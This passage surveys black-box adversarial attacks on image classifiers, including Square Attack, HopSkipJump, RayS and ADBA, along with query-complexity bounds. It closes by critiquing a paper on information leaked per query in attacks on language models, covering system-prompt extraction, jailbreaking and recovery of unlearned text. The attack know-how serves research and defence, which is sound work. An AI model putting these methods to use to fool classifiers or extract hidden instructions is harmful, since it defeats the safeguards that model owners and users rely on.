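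*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 score-based attacks using shared code. Square Attack was the best random search method, and SignHunter was the best of those that estimate a gradient from queries alone. MCG performed best overall, but it is a hybrid attack because it also uses surrogate models. A later paper, *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, takes its six score-based attacks and their settings from this benchmark.

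Attacks succeeded much more often with a larger perturbation budget. In untargeted attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50, Square Attack's success rate rose from 31% at 1/255 to 100% at 32/255. At 32/255, every other method also reached 100% except the random-direction method of Ilyas and colleagues, which reached 79%. Zheng and colleagues also found that two newer designs, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, were harder to attack than ResNet-50 or VGG-19, since most attacks needed more queries relative to their success rate.

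Newer attacks have reduced the number of queries further. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) present an attack called RIBA. For each image, RIBA trains a small network on the target's answers so far to predict how well a new change will work. It can then improve its next proposal many times before querying the target again. The researchers tested it on 9,498 CIFAR-10 images against a ResNet-18, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

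| Attack | Success | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, an earlier random search | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |

Square Attack already succeeded on every image, so RIBA could only make the attack cheaper.

### Classifiers trained to resist attack

Success rates are much lower against adversarially trained classifiers. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested two attacks that use both queries and surrogates, BASES and TREMBA, on two versions of ResNet-50. BASES's success rate fell from 81.1% on the ordinary version to 2.8% on a robust one, and TREMBA's fell from 89.6% to 3.6%. In *BlackboxBench*, adversarial training lowered success rates but hardly changed the number of queries per successful attack. This suggests that some images remain about as easy to attack as before, while attacks on others run out of queries before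 they succeed.

But white-box attacks may do no better against such classifiers. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested their black-box Square Attack on two classifiers of handwritten digits that had been standard challenges for white-box attacks. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, Square Attack left the classifier from Mądry and colleagues with 88.25% accuracy, while the best known attack left it with 88.13%. On the other classifier, TRADES, Square Attack beat the best earlier attack, leaving 92.58% accuracy instead of 93.33%. These results took many queries, with up to 50 runs per image and up to 20,000 queries per run.

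Score-based attacks sometimes do much better than attacks that use the model's gradients. On the classifier from Mądry and colleagues, with the total length of the change limited to 2.0, projected gradient descent with 100 random starts reduced accuracy to 59.8%. Square Attack reduced it to 16.7% in a single run of at most 10,000 queries. The cause is *gradient masking*, in which a model's gradients are a poor guide to successful changes, even though such changes exist within the limit. Gradient masking also hinders score-based attacks that estimate the gradient from very small changes, but not searches that test large ones.

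### Inputs that only a white-box attack breaks

On some images, by contrast, every score-based attack that Zheng and colleagues tried either failed or needed a very large number of queries. In their plots of the classifier's decision boundaries, these images tend to lie far from the nearest boundary. The researchers traced two attacks on three images to explain why projected gradient descent, a white-box attack, can succeed where the score-based random-direction method fails. Projected gradient descent could keep correcting its direction near the boundary, while the random-direction method approached gradually along imprecise estimates. Three images are too few to establish this explanation, but the square-root calculation supports it.

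If an image is far from the decision boundary, even a white-box attacker has to use much of the perturbation budget. If the budget is only three times the length a white-box attacker needs, a score-based attacker needs a direction whose cosine with the true gradient is about one third. Finding one takes more than 33,000 queries for an image with 150,528 values. An attack with the usual limit of 10,000 queries would fail, although the image is vulnerable and the scores contain the necessary information. Methods that exploit the structure of images can do better than this estimate, but they too can tolerate less error on images far from the boundary.

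Because different attacks can succeed on different images, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) combines three white-box attacks with Square Attack in a standard test called AutoAttack. AutoAttack counts a model as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

### What the attacker needs

A score-based attacker needs numerical scores that respond to changes in the input. The methods above assume that the target returns a score for every label. With only the top label and its score, a modified attack by Ilyas and colleagues needed about four times as many queries, and attacks that use only labels usually need even more. The scores must also be accurate enough to guide the search, so defences such as *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) are designed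 to make them misleading.

In 2018, the image-recognition company Clarifai charged about $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At that rate, the median targeted attack by Ilyas and colleagues would have cost about $28, and an average Square Attack on ResNet-50 would have cost less than 20 cents.

Gradient estimation also requires precise control of the input. *ZOO* uses test changes of 0.0001, about a fortieth of one step on the 256-step colour scale. If a service accepts only ordinary image files, rounding will erase changes this small. The attacker then has to use larger test changes, which make the estimate less accurate, or a method like Square Attack, whose changes are large enough to survive rounding.

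The attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture or weights, have any of its training data, or own a similar model. Instead, the attacker can rely largely on general knowledge about images, such as the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to affect a classifier in similar ways. This knowledge doesn't have to fit the target closely. Square Attack succeeded on every image with initial squares covering from 1.25% to 40% of a picture, and it worked on three classifiers whose filters have gaps between the pixels they read.

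The finished input has already fooled the target, so it will work again in the real attack if the target always gives the same answer to the same input. This method would suit Katzir and Elovici's airport traveller, provided he could query the same system beforehand and the altered image still fooled it after being captured by the airport's camera.

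## Attacks that see only the model's decision

A decision-based attacker sends an image and gets back only a label. Suppose a small change lowers the score of the correct label, "panda", from 0.80 to 0.79. A score-based attacker would see that the change helped, but a decision-based attacker gets "panda" both times and cannot tell whether it did.

Chen and Gu (2020) explain in *RayS* that an attacker who sees only the model's decision can find useful information only near the decision boundary, where a tiny change to the input can alter the label. Elsewhere, small changes leave the label the same, so any slope measured from it is zero, and the attacker has to reach the boundary first.

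### Finding the boundary

The attacker usually starts from an image that the model already gives the wrong label, however different it looks from the original, and then moves it towards the original. Random noise usually works as the starting image for an untargeted attack. For a targeted attack, the attacker can start from any picture that the model already gives the wanted label.

The label changes somewhere on the straight line between the original and the starting image. The attacker finds this point by binary search, testing the midpoint of the remaining segment and discarding half of it each time. In this example, the boundary lies 30% of the way from the original to the starting image.

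| Query | Position tested | Label | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Wrong | 0% and 50% |
| 2 | 25% | Correct | 25% and 50% |
| 3 | 37.5% | Wrong | 25% and 37.5% |
| 4 | 31.25% | Wrong | 25% and 31.25% |
| 5 | 28.125% | Correct | 28.125% and 31.25% |

Ten queries locate the boundary to within 1/1024 of the whole distance. The image found there has the wrong label, but it is still a visible blend of two pictures. The attacker now needs to find a part of the boundary closer to the original.

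### Estimating the direction of the boundary

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, estimate which way the boundary faces from the labels of random points around the boundary image $x_b$. They draw $n$ random directions $u_i$, take a small step of length $\delta$ along each, and average the directions:

$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x_b+\delta u_i)\,u_i$$

Here $\phi$ is 1 if the point has a label the attacker wants and -1 if it doesn't. Directions that cross into the wanted region count positively and the others negatively, so the average tends to point straight across the boundary.

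This resembles gradient estimation from scores, except that each direction has a weight of 1 or -1 instead of the measured change in loss. If the boundary is locally flat and $x_b$ lies exactly on it, the cosine between the estimate and the true direction in $d$ dimensions is about

$$\cos\varphi \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}} \approx 0.8\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}$$

when $n$ is much smaller than $d$. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, 100 labels give a cosine of about 0.021. A score-based attacker who spends 100 queries on 50 forward-and-backward pairs gets 0.018, or 0.026 by comparing 100 points with a single central value. At the boundary, labels are therefore almost as good a guide to direction as scores. Most of the extra cost comes from reaching the boundary and staying close to it.

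The point $x_b$ must be very close to the boundary, because a random step of length $\delta$ moves only about $\delta/\sqrt{d}$ across the boundary and the rest of the movement is parallel to it. If $x_b$ lies four times that distance from the boundary, fewer than 1 in 5,000 random points will have a different label from $x_b$. With the settings that Chen and colleagues recommend for attacks that minimise the total length of the change, the binary search needs about 26 queries for an image of this size. They also subtract the average label from each $\phi$, which makes the estimate less noisy when most of the points fall on one side.

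The attacker then steps away from the boundary into the wrongly labelled region and searches back towards the original. Suppose the boundary is a flat wall 1 unit from the original, and the attacker is on the wall, 3 units to the side of the point nearest the original and so 3.16 units from the original itself. After a step of 3 units straight out from the wall, the line back to the original crosses the wall only 0.75 units to the side, and the distance falls to 1.25 units. Real estimates of the outward direction are much less accurate, so the attacker has to repeat the cycle many times.

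Other attacks use the same estimate differently. GeoDA, described in the survey *Back in Black*, goes back to the original image in each round and moves along the estimated direction until the label changes. It relies on the decision boundary being nearly flat close to ordinary images.

### From random walks to HopSkipJump

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first decision-based attack to work on large image classifiers. It takes a random walk along the decision boundary without estimating a direction. Each step moves sideways at a constant distance from the original image, then slightly towards it. The attack keeps the step if the label is still wrong and discards it otherwise. It adjusts the step size so that about half of the sideways moves keep the wrong label, which indicates that the boundary is roughly flat at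 that scale.

With enough queries, the Boundary Attack found changes about as small as those from leading white-box attacks, but it made little use of the steps it discarded. HopSkipJump estimates which direction to move using both the queries that change the model's decision and those that don't, so it needs far fewer queries. The table gives the median total length of the change on 100 ImageNet images, with a ResNet-50 as the target and colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

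| Goal and attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, Boundary Attack | 36.9 | 32.0 | 2.7 |
| Any wrong label, HopSkipJump | 9.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| A chosen wrong label, Boundary Attack | 87.5 | 82.9 | 40.9 |
| A chosen wrong label, HopSkipJump | 72.0 | 38.8 | 11.0 |

For comparison, Chen and colleagues cite an average of 0.96 for a targeted white-box attack, and targeted HopSkipJump didn't come close to that within 25,000 queries. They suggest that the attack may get stuck on a poor stretch of the boundary because it starts from an arbitrary image of the target class.

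### Ray search

Chen and Gu designed RayS for limits on how much each colour value can change. It considers only changes that move every colour value up or down by the same amount $r$. Each pattern of ups and downs defines a ray leading away from the original image. Instead of estimating a direction, RayS searches for the pattern whose ray reaches a wrong label at the smallest $r$.

Here is how an untargeted run might go:

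1. Raise every value. At $r = 1$, the picture is completely white and almost certainly has the wrong label. A binary search finds that the label changes at $r = 0.40$.
2. Reverse the pattern in the top half of the image and test it at $r = 0.40$. The label is correct, so discard this pattern after a single query.
3. Reverse the bottom half instead and test it at $r = 0.40$. The label is wrong, so this pattern is at least as good. A binary search finds its boundary at $r = 0.22$.
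4. Continue with quarters, eighths and smaller blocks, and stop when $r$ is within the perturbation budget.

The single test in steps 2 and 3 saves most of the queries, because the attack runs a full binary search only on patterns that have already matched the best one so far. Large blocks help for the same reason as the squares in Square Attack. With enough queries, a simple version that reverses one value at a time is guaranteed to reach a pattern that no single reversal can improve, though a very different pattern might be better.

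Like Square Attack, RayS can succeed against models whose gradients mislead white-box attacks. Chen and Gu found that on several defended models, RayS lowered accuracy by up to 28 percentage points more than projected gradient descent did.

### Comparing directions without locating the boundary

Binary search is still the part of RayS that uses the most queries. Rossi (*DeltaBound Attack*, 2022) notes that a good estimate of the distance to the boundary usually takes four to eight queries, whereas checking whether that distance is shorter than a given value takes one. His attack first tests each new direction at slightly less than the shortest distance found so far, and estimates the distance to the boundary only if the direction is a worthwhile improvement.

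*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) compares patterns without measuring them precisely. The attack creates two new patterns by reversing two neighbouring blocks, then looks for any value of $r$ at which one pattern gives a wrong label and the other doesn't. Suppose the best $r$ so far is 0.22, and the new patterns reach the boundary at 0.10 and 0.16, though the attacker doesn't know these two values. At 0.22, both patterns give a wrong label. At 0.11, only the first does, so it is better. After these four queries, the attack keeps the first pattern, records 0.11 as the best $r$ and moves on.

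In theory, a comparison should also take four queries on average. If the attacker tests at the median of the likely boundary distances, each pattern has a 50% chance of giving a wrong label. The two results differ half the time, so a comparison takes an average of two rounds, with two queries in each. This assumes that the two distances are independent, which isn't strictly true of patterns that differ in only two blocks. In tests on six ImageNet classifiers, the version that uses the median averaged 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison. Wang and colleagues put the binary search in RayS at about ten queries.

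Attackers can also save queries by doing more computation. In *SoK*, Suya and his co-authors found that an attack using Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the target's answers so far, beat RayS at low query counts in untargeted attacks on Inception v3. The Bayesian attack took much longer to run, and they couldn't get it to work for targeted attacks.

### The cost of losing the scores

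For untargeted attacks, recent decision-based methods succeed almost as often as score-based ones but need more queries. The table combines results from Wang and colleagues with those for Square Attack, all with a budget of 0.05 per colour value and a limit of 10,000 queries. The averages cover only successful attacks.

| Attack | Feedback | ResNet-50: success | ResNet-50: average queries | Inception v3: success | Inception v3: average queries |
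|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Label | 12.7% | 1,220 | 21.9% | 734 |
| RayS | Label | 98.8% | 1,244 | 98.8% | 672 |
| ADBA, median version | Label | 99.3% | 686 | 99.7% | 418 |
| Square Attack | All scores | 100% | 73 | 99.7% | 197 |

The best decision-based attack used about twice as many queries as Square Attack on Inception v3 and nine times as many on ResNet-50. These ratios are rough because the two studies may have used differently trained versions of the same architectures.

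The HopSkipJump rates also look too low. In their own test on a ResNet-50, Chen and colleagues reduced the largest change to any colour value to a median of 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so at least half of their attacks would have met the 0.05 limit. Different settings or images may explain the discrepancy, but it is a reason to be cautious about results from researchers who test a rival's method against their own.

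### When an extra score doesn't help

The gap is much larger for targeted attacks, where Suya and colleagues contrast 20% success when the attacker sees only labels with near-perfect success when it sees every score. They also tested the intermediate case, where the target returns its top label and that label's score.

In an untargeted attack, the top score is often all the attacker needs, because the correct label stays on top until the attack succeeds. In a targeted attack, the target label usually starts far down the list, so the attacker can't see its score. Ilyas and colleagues dealt with this by starting from an image of the target class and gradually moving it towards the original image while keeping the target label on top.

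Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack in the same way. The earlier attack's fixed rule for when to move closer to the original image didn't work, so they wrote one that relaxes after ten failed attempts in a row. With up to 100,000 queries per image, their version clearly beat the earlier attack. But SignFlip, a decision-based attack that ignores the score, did even better over most of that range.

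The extra score can't hurt an attacker, who could always ignore it and run SignFlip, so the result reflects the available algorithms and not the value of the information. The top score may be hard to use because it doesn't show how close the runner-up is. If the wanted label scores 0.41, the next label could score 0.40, with the boundary very near, or 0.05, with the boundary much farther away. An attacker who sees every score can tell these cases apart.

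The 20% figure likewise shows only what one algorithm achieved with labels. A better algorithm could achieve more with the same labels.

### Targeted attacks since then

Newer results suggest there was room for improvement, although none exactly repeats the comparison in *SoK*. *GuidedRay* tested decision-based attacks on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, with 5,000 queries per image.

| Attack | Goal | Budget per value | Success |
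|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | Any wrong label | 0.03 | 93.4% |
| RayS | A chosen wrong label | 0.2 | 0% |
| HopSkipJump, one reference picture | A chosen wrong label | 0.2 | 35.5% |
| GuidedRay, one reference picture | A chosen wrong label | 0.2 | 40.2% |
| GuidedRay, thirty reference pictures | A chosen wrong label | 0.2 | 77.4% |

RayS fails completely at the targeted task, despite a budget almost seven times as large, because it can't find a starting image that gets the target label. A white picture works as a starting point when any wrong label counts, but it is very unlikely to get one particular label out of 1,000. In a separate test of this first stage, RayS didn't find a usable pattern within 10,000 queries on any of the images.

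GuidedRay builds its patterns from reference pictures of the target class. It rotates, crops, recolours or adds noise to a reference, records whether each colour value is higher or lower than in the original, and tests the pattern with one query. Within 10,000 queries, it found a usable pattern for 42.0% of images with one reference picture and 75.1% with ten. These rates are close to its overall success rates, which suggests that most failures happen before the search for a smaller change begins.

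This bottleneck partly results from the method. A reference image already has the wanted label, so HopSkipJump can start from it directly. GuidedRay keeps the direction of each difference but discards its size, and the resulting image often loses the wanted label. Both attacks still fail on most images when they have only one reference.

Targeted attacks still do much worse when they see only labels than when they see scores. Square Attack, which uses scores, produced the chosen label on every image tested against Inception v3, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and fewer than 5,000 queries on average. Decision-based attacks also do badly against classifiers trained to resist attack. On two such CIFAR-10 models, GuidedRay's targeted success rate was 5.7% after 5,000 queries, and no other attack in the comparison exceeded 1.3%.

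### What a decision-based attacker needs

The attacker first needs a valid starting point, which is easy to find if any wrong label will do. But an attacker who wants a face recognition system to mistake him for a particular employee needs a photograph that the system already recognises as that employee.

The attacker also has to send many nearly identical images, a pattern the model's owner may be able to detect. A rate limit alone may not slow the attacker much. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute, enough for 10,000 queries in under six minutes.

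Some methods need finer control of the input than ordinary image files allow. When the attacker's current image is 10 units from the original, the recommended HopSkipJump settings change a typical colour value by less than 1/20,000 of a step on the 256-level scale. Rounding to whole steps would erase such changes, and larger changes give a less accurate estimate if the boundary curves. Ray search can work in whole colour steps, and eight queries are enough to find the boundary among 256 levels.

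Finally, the target has to give stable answers. One wrong answer in a binary search can make the attacker discard the half that contains the boundary. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that ten in a row are correct is about 60%. Brendel and colleagues expected decision-based attacks to cope better with randomness in a model than score-based attacks do. This is plausible far from the boundary, where a little noise rarely changes the label, but less so near it, where these attacks get most of their information. The finished image is often near the boundary too, so an attacker who expects a camera or printer to alter it can use part of the perturbation budget to move it further past the boundary.

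## How much information an attack needs in principle

Within a few years, label-only attacks on image classifiers went from needing tens of thousands of queries to needing hundreds. A new algorithm could lower the number again, so these counts don't show how little information an attack needs in principle. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) looked for a lower bound that holds for every algorithm.

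### Defining the minimum

Głuch and Urbanke consider a classifier with two labels and an attacker who can move each input by a distance of at most $\epsilon$. A white-box attacker could cause errors on a share $\eta$ of all inputs. The black-box attacker can only send $q$ inputs, choosing each based on earlier answers, and learns one of the two labels each time. The attacker then loses access and must commit to a rule for changing every possible input. The attack succeeds if the rule causes errors on at least $\eta/2$ of inputs. For example, if a white-box attacker could cause errors on 80% of inputs, the rule must cause errors on at least 40%.

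The *query complexity* is the smallest number of queries $q$ with which some attacker succeeds against at least 99% of the models that training might produce. These models differ because each is trained on a different random sample of data.

This attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the distribution of the data, the correct label of every input and the learning algorithm. Only the training sample and any random numbers used in training are secret. An attacker who knew those too could retrain the target exactly and would need no queries. Without them, the attacker can still train any number of surrogates with the same algorithm. Few real transfer attackers are in a better position, though some have part of the target's training data.

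This criterion for success is less strict than having to fool a chosen target on a chosen input, because the attacker may fail on half of the vulnerable inputs. Głuch and Urbanke mention a single-input alternative, and the main proof works for both.

### Each yes-or-no answer can at most double the chance of success

Three yes-or-no answers have eight possible combinations. Once the attacker has settled on a method, each combination leads to one particular attack, so the method can produce at most eight different attacks. With $q$ answers, it can produce at most $2^q$.

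Let $s$ be the highest success rate that any single attack, fixed in advance, can have against a randomly trained target. For each entry on the list, the chance that the answers lead to it and that it then works is at most $s$. Adding up the entries, the attacker's overall chance of success $P$ is at most $2^q s$, and therefore

$$q \ge \log_2\frac{P}{s}$$

Głuch and Urbanke prove this using entropy, but the simple count gives the same result. Making random choices doesn't help the attacker, because a randomised method is a mixture of fixed ones and can't do better than the best of them.

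An attacker who sends no queries has to commit to one fixed attack, so $s$ is also the success rate of the best possible transfer attack. The formula gives the minimum information an attacker needs to raise that rate to a reliable level.

| Success rate of the best fixed attack | Fewest yes-or-no answers for 99% success | Fewest if the attacker only tests finished attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
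| 25% | 2 | 3 |
| 1% | 7 | 98 |
| One in a million | 20 | 989,999 |

The last column is for an attacker with a single input who tests finished candidates one at a time and uses the first that works. Each verdict adds only one attack to the list, so $q$ verdicts give a success rate of at most $(q+1)s$. This method is almost as good as the theoretical best when transfer already works a quarter of the time, but when transfer almost never works, the attacker needs questions whose answers rule out many possible targets at once.

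A measured transfer rate can't simply replace $s$, because it gives only an upper limit on the minimum number of answers an attack needs. Katzir and Elovici's altered digits fooled 8% of targets on average, for which the formula gives a minimum of four answers. If a better attack could fool 40% without queries, the minimum would be two.

The same calculation applies to more detailed answers. A label from a list of 1,000 can narrow the possibilities a thousandfold, so the minimum for the one-in-a-million case falls from twenty yes-or-no answers to two labels. A full set of confidence scores has so many possible values that the minimum falls to one. This is consistent with the advantage of score-based attacks, but it doesn't predict how large that advantage will be.

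### Why a low minimum doesn't mean an easy attack

Suppose an attacker has one image and about a million ways to alter it. Each plausible target misclassifies exactly one of the altered versions, and every version is equally likely. The formula gives a minimum of twenty yes-or-no answers, which would be enough if each question could rule out half of the remaining versions. But a classifier accepts only images, so each query tests one version, and a "no" rules out only that version. To have a 99% chance of success, the attacker has to test nearly all of them.

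Computing power can also be an obstacle. Even if the answers to its queries single out the target from all plausible models, the attacker still has to work out which attack would fool it. Głuch and Urbanke assume an attacker that can do this instantly, but a real one may be unable to do it. Their result is therefore a lower bound on the number of queries, and the best practical attack may need far more.

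### Nearest neighbours and quadratic networks

Głuch and Urbanke apply the theorem to two simple learning methods. One is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Their test data lie on two parallel line segments of length $m$, a distance $z$ apart. Each segment has its own label, and there are about $2m$ training examples in total.

By chance, the training examples leave some wide gaps. An input in the middle of a gap may be nearly as close to an example on the other segment as to one on its own, so a small push can give it the wrong label. Distant gaps are almost unrelated, so finding one helps little in finding another. The chance that a fixed attack comes close to the white-box result shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows. Taking the logarithm of this chance shows that, when pushes can be no longer than $z/10$, the attacker needs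 a number of queries at least proportional to $m$.

The proof applies to attackers who must cause more than three quarters of the white-box error for 90% of trained models, a requirement stricter than the general definition. An attacker who needs to cause only half the white-box error might need fewer queries.

On the same data, a method that separates the two labels with a straight line would be much easier to copy. Głuch and Urbanke expect that an attacker could find the line with two binary searches, however many training examples there were. But a classifier that is easy to copy isn't necessarily easy to fool, because some of these methods put the line midway between the segments, too far away for a perturbation of $z/10$ to move a point across it.

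The other example is a quadratic neural network, which squares the values in its one hidden layer. It has to tell apart points on two spheres in $d$ dimensions that share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.3. In an earlier experiment with 500 dimensions and a million training examples, the network's estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$, but moving inputs by about 0.18 was enough to cause errors on half of them.

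Głuch and Urbanke argue that attacking this network takes at least on the order of $d$ queries, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. They prove this only for a simplified model, in which all the errors lie in one cap-shaped region pointing in a random direction. The attacker has to find that direction, so the result fits the earlier estimate that the number of labels needed to do so grows in proportion to $d$. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that takes about $d^2$ numbers to describe. They therefore expect that an attack with on the order of $d^2$ queries exists, but they don't construct one. For 500 dimensions, ignoring constant factors, the two estimates are 500 and 250,000 queries.

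### When accuracy and randomness help the defender

A further theorem connects query complexity with ordinary accuracy. Let $\delta$ be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs. Suppose that, for every input within the attacker's reach, at most a share $C\delta$ of the models that training might produce get it wrong. Then

$$q \ge \log_2\frac{\eta}{3C\delta}$$

A fixed attack moves each input to one point, where few models make an error. Averaged over models, the attack therefore causes errors on at most $C\delta$ of inputs. This average limits how many models it can succeed against, meaning cause errors on at least $\eta/2$ of inputs, to a share of at most about $2C\delta/\eta$.

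If the quadratic network with an error rate of $10^{-20}$ meets the condition with $C = 1$, an attacker needs at least 64 queries. For a classifier with an error rate of 1%, the formula gives a minimum of only six queries, even if a white-box attacker could cause errors on every input.

Attacks that transfer between models can remove the theorem's protection entirely. If one altered image fools 60% of plausible models, $C\delta$ must be at least 0.6, and the formula gives a negative number. The theorem protects models whose mistakes are unrelated, but ImageNet classifiers make related mistakes, which is why some attacks transfer between them.

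A defender can also make mistakes less predictable by adding randomness. Głuch and Urbanke describe a method that does this for any classifier while at most doubling its error rate. But its guarantee weakens quickly in high dimensions. If we ignore an unknown constant, the guarantee would hold against 100 queries on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels only if the attacker's changes were limited to about 1/39,000 of the distance between the classes.

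### Tasks where an attacker needs no queries

When $s$ is close to 1, a transfer attack is already reliable. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) uses cryptography to construct a classification task where this provably happens. An attacker can prepare inputs that every efficient defender gets wrong and can't distinguish from ordinary inputs. The attacker needs no access to the defender's model and uses less computing power than the defender.

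This is a counterexample to any claim that reliable attacks always need information from the target. However, it is very artificial, and the attacker can choose the inputs instead of having to make small changes to given ones. The researchers also prove that such attacks are impossible when the task has bounded VC dimension. The VC dimension of a class of models is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If it is bounded, a defence exists that works even against attackers with unlimited computing power.

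Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that every learnable classification task has either an attack that fools all defenders with much less computing power or a defence that withstands all attackers with much less. "Much less" means roughly the square root, so an attack or defence that uses $10^{26}$ operations is only guaranteed to work against opponents who use fewer than about $10^{13}$. For tasks that can have many valid answers, such as generating text, the guarantee fails when the gap in computing power is slightly smaller. Under cryptographic assumptions, the researchers construct a task of this kind that has neither a transferable attack nor a defence in the form of a fixed model, although a defender can still withstand attacks by doing more computation after seeing the input.

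### Measuring answers in bits

A model's answer can be a yes or no that is sometimes wrong, or a whole text. We can compare such answers by how much they reduce the attacker's uncertainty about a secret $T$. The *entropy* $H(T)$ measures this uncertainty, and is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and about 20 bits for one of a million equally likely possibilities. The *mutual information* $I(Z;T)$ is the average amount by which seeing the answer $Z$ reduces it. An answer that always reveals the result of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit, and one that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits.

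Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use this measure for attacks on language models. Their main theorem is that an attacker who wants an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ needs at least

$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

queries, where $I$ is the most that a single answer can reveal about the secret. For an error rate of 1%, the top of the fraction is 6.6.

The theorem is false. If the secret is a fair coin toss and each answer reveals it exactly, one query is enough to learn it with certainty, but the formula gives a minimum of 6.6. As the error rate shrinks, the formula's minimum keeps growing, even though one query is still enough.

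Noise in the answers doesn't protect the formula, because an attacker can collect several independent answers and go with the majority. The table shows how many are enough for an error rate of 1%.

| How often each answer is right | Bits per answer | Minimum in the theorem | Minimum from Fano's inequality | Enough in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% of the time | 0.53 | 13 | 2 | 5 |
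| 75% of the time | 0.19 | 36 | 5 | 19 |

### What Fano's inequality supports

Kaneko and Baldwin's proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result about how much information someone must have to guess a secret with few errors. For a secret with two possible values, it gives

$$N \cdot I \ge H(T) - h(\varepsilon)$$

Here $h(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $\varepsilon$. The proof then uses the bound $h(\varepsilon) \le \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. Combining the two gives $N \cdot I \ge H(T) - \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. Kaneko and Baldwin instead conclude that $N \cdot I \ge \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, which drops $H(T)$ and reverses a sign.

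The correct minimum is

$$N \ge \frac{H(T) - h(\varepsilon)}{I}$$

For the coin toss with exact answers and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 0.92, so the attacker needs at least one query. As the allowed error rate approaches zero, the bound rises only to $H(T)/I$. The number of noisy answers needed keeps growing, as the last column of the table suggests, but Fano's inequality is too weak to show this.

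For the leak rate $I$, the theorem uses the most that an answer could reveal to an attacker who knows nothing yet. An adaptive attacker may be able to ask more revealing questions once earlier answers have narrowed the possibilities, so $I$ has to be the most that an answer could reveal at any stage of the attack.

For secrets with many possible values, the paper derives a different minimum by a sound argument, under the assumption that the answers are independent once the secret is fixed. With $K$ equally likely values, it is

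$$N \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I}$$

At an error rate of 1%, this exceeds the theorem's figure once there are more than about 210 possible values. The original formula is then still true, but it understates the information needed. If a hidden text has 400 bits of uncertainty, recovering it exactly requires about 395 bits, compared with the theorem's 6.6. The size of the secret matters most. The paper's extension to continuous secrets fails because the minimum it starts from levels off as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

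*Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi, 2022) uses variants of Fano's inequality to bound how well an attacker can reconstruct the training data of a model trained with differential privacy, which hides the influence of individual examples.

A related version connects leaked bits with the success rate of transfer. Suppose the secret is which of the plausible models the attacker is facing, and the best fixed attack works with probability $s$. To succeed with a higher probability $P$, the attacker needs

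$$N \ge \frac{1}{I}\left[P\log_2\frac{P}{s} + (1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{1-s}\right]$$

The bracketed term is the number of bits the attacker must learn about the target. Raising the success rate from 25% to 99% takes about 1.9 bits, and raising it from one in a million to 99% takes 19.7. Both are close to the numbers of yes-or-no answers found by counting. If each answer reveals at most 0.1 bits, the attacker needs at least 20 queries in the first case and 197 in the second.

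Kaneko and Baldwin's theorem has not been corrected. It is still in the final conference version, and the abstract on the conference website repeats the formula. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, MBZUAI, presents it as proved and tight. *Spore* (2026), which describes an attack for extracting private information from language models, uses it unchanged.

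### What the experiments measured

The experiments don't depend on the theorem being true. Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven models: three sizes of OLMo 2, two versions of Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-4o-mini, which the paper labels GPT-4. The three tasks were extracting the developer's hidden instructions, jailbreaking the model, and recovering articles that the researchers had trained it to forget.

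The experiments varied what the attacker could see. In the most restrictive setting, the attacker saw only the text of the answer. In others, the attacker also saw the model's visible reasoning, its logits (the raw scores that determine the probability of each piece of text), or both. Two of the attacks were adaptive, meaning they used earlier replies to improve the next attempt. For comparison, a non-adaptive attack kept rephrasing the request without using the replies. Every attack stopped after 2,000 queries.

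The adaptive attacks needed about a thousand queries with the text alone, about a hundred with logits as well, and a few dozen with the visible reasoning. These figures are rough, and the paper is inconsistent about them. Its results section reports that revealing both extra signals reduces the number of queries by about a factor of ten, while its conclusion gives a factor of between ten and a hundred for extra signals.

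The researchers estimated the leakage by training neural networks to detect how closely the visible output was related to the attack's success. They plotted the number of queries against the leakage, both on logarithmic scales, and fitted straight lines. A slope of -1 means halving the leakage doubles the number of queries. For adaptive attacks, the average slopes for the seven models were all between -0.97 and -1.03. For the non-adaptive attack, they ranged from -0.32 to 0.26, as one might expect if the attacker ignores the extra information.

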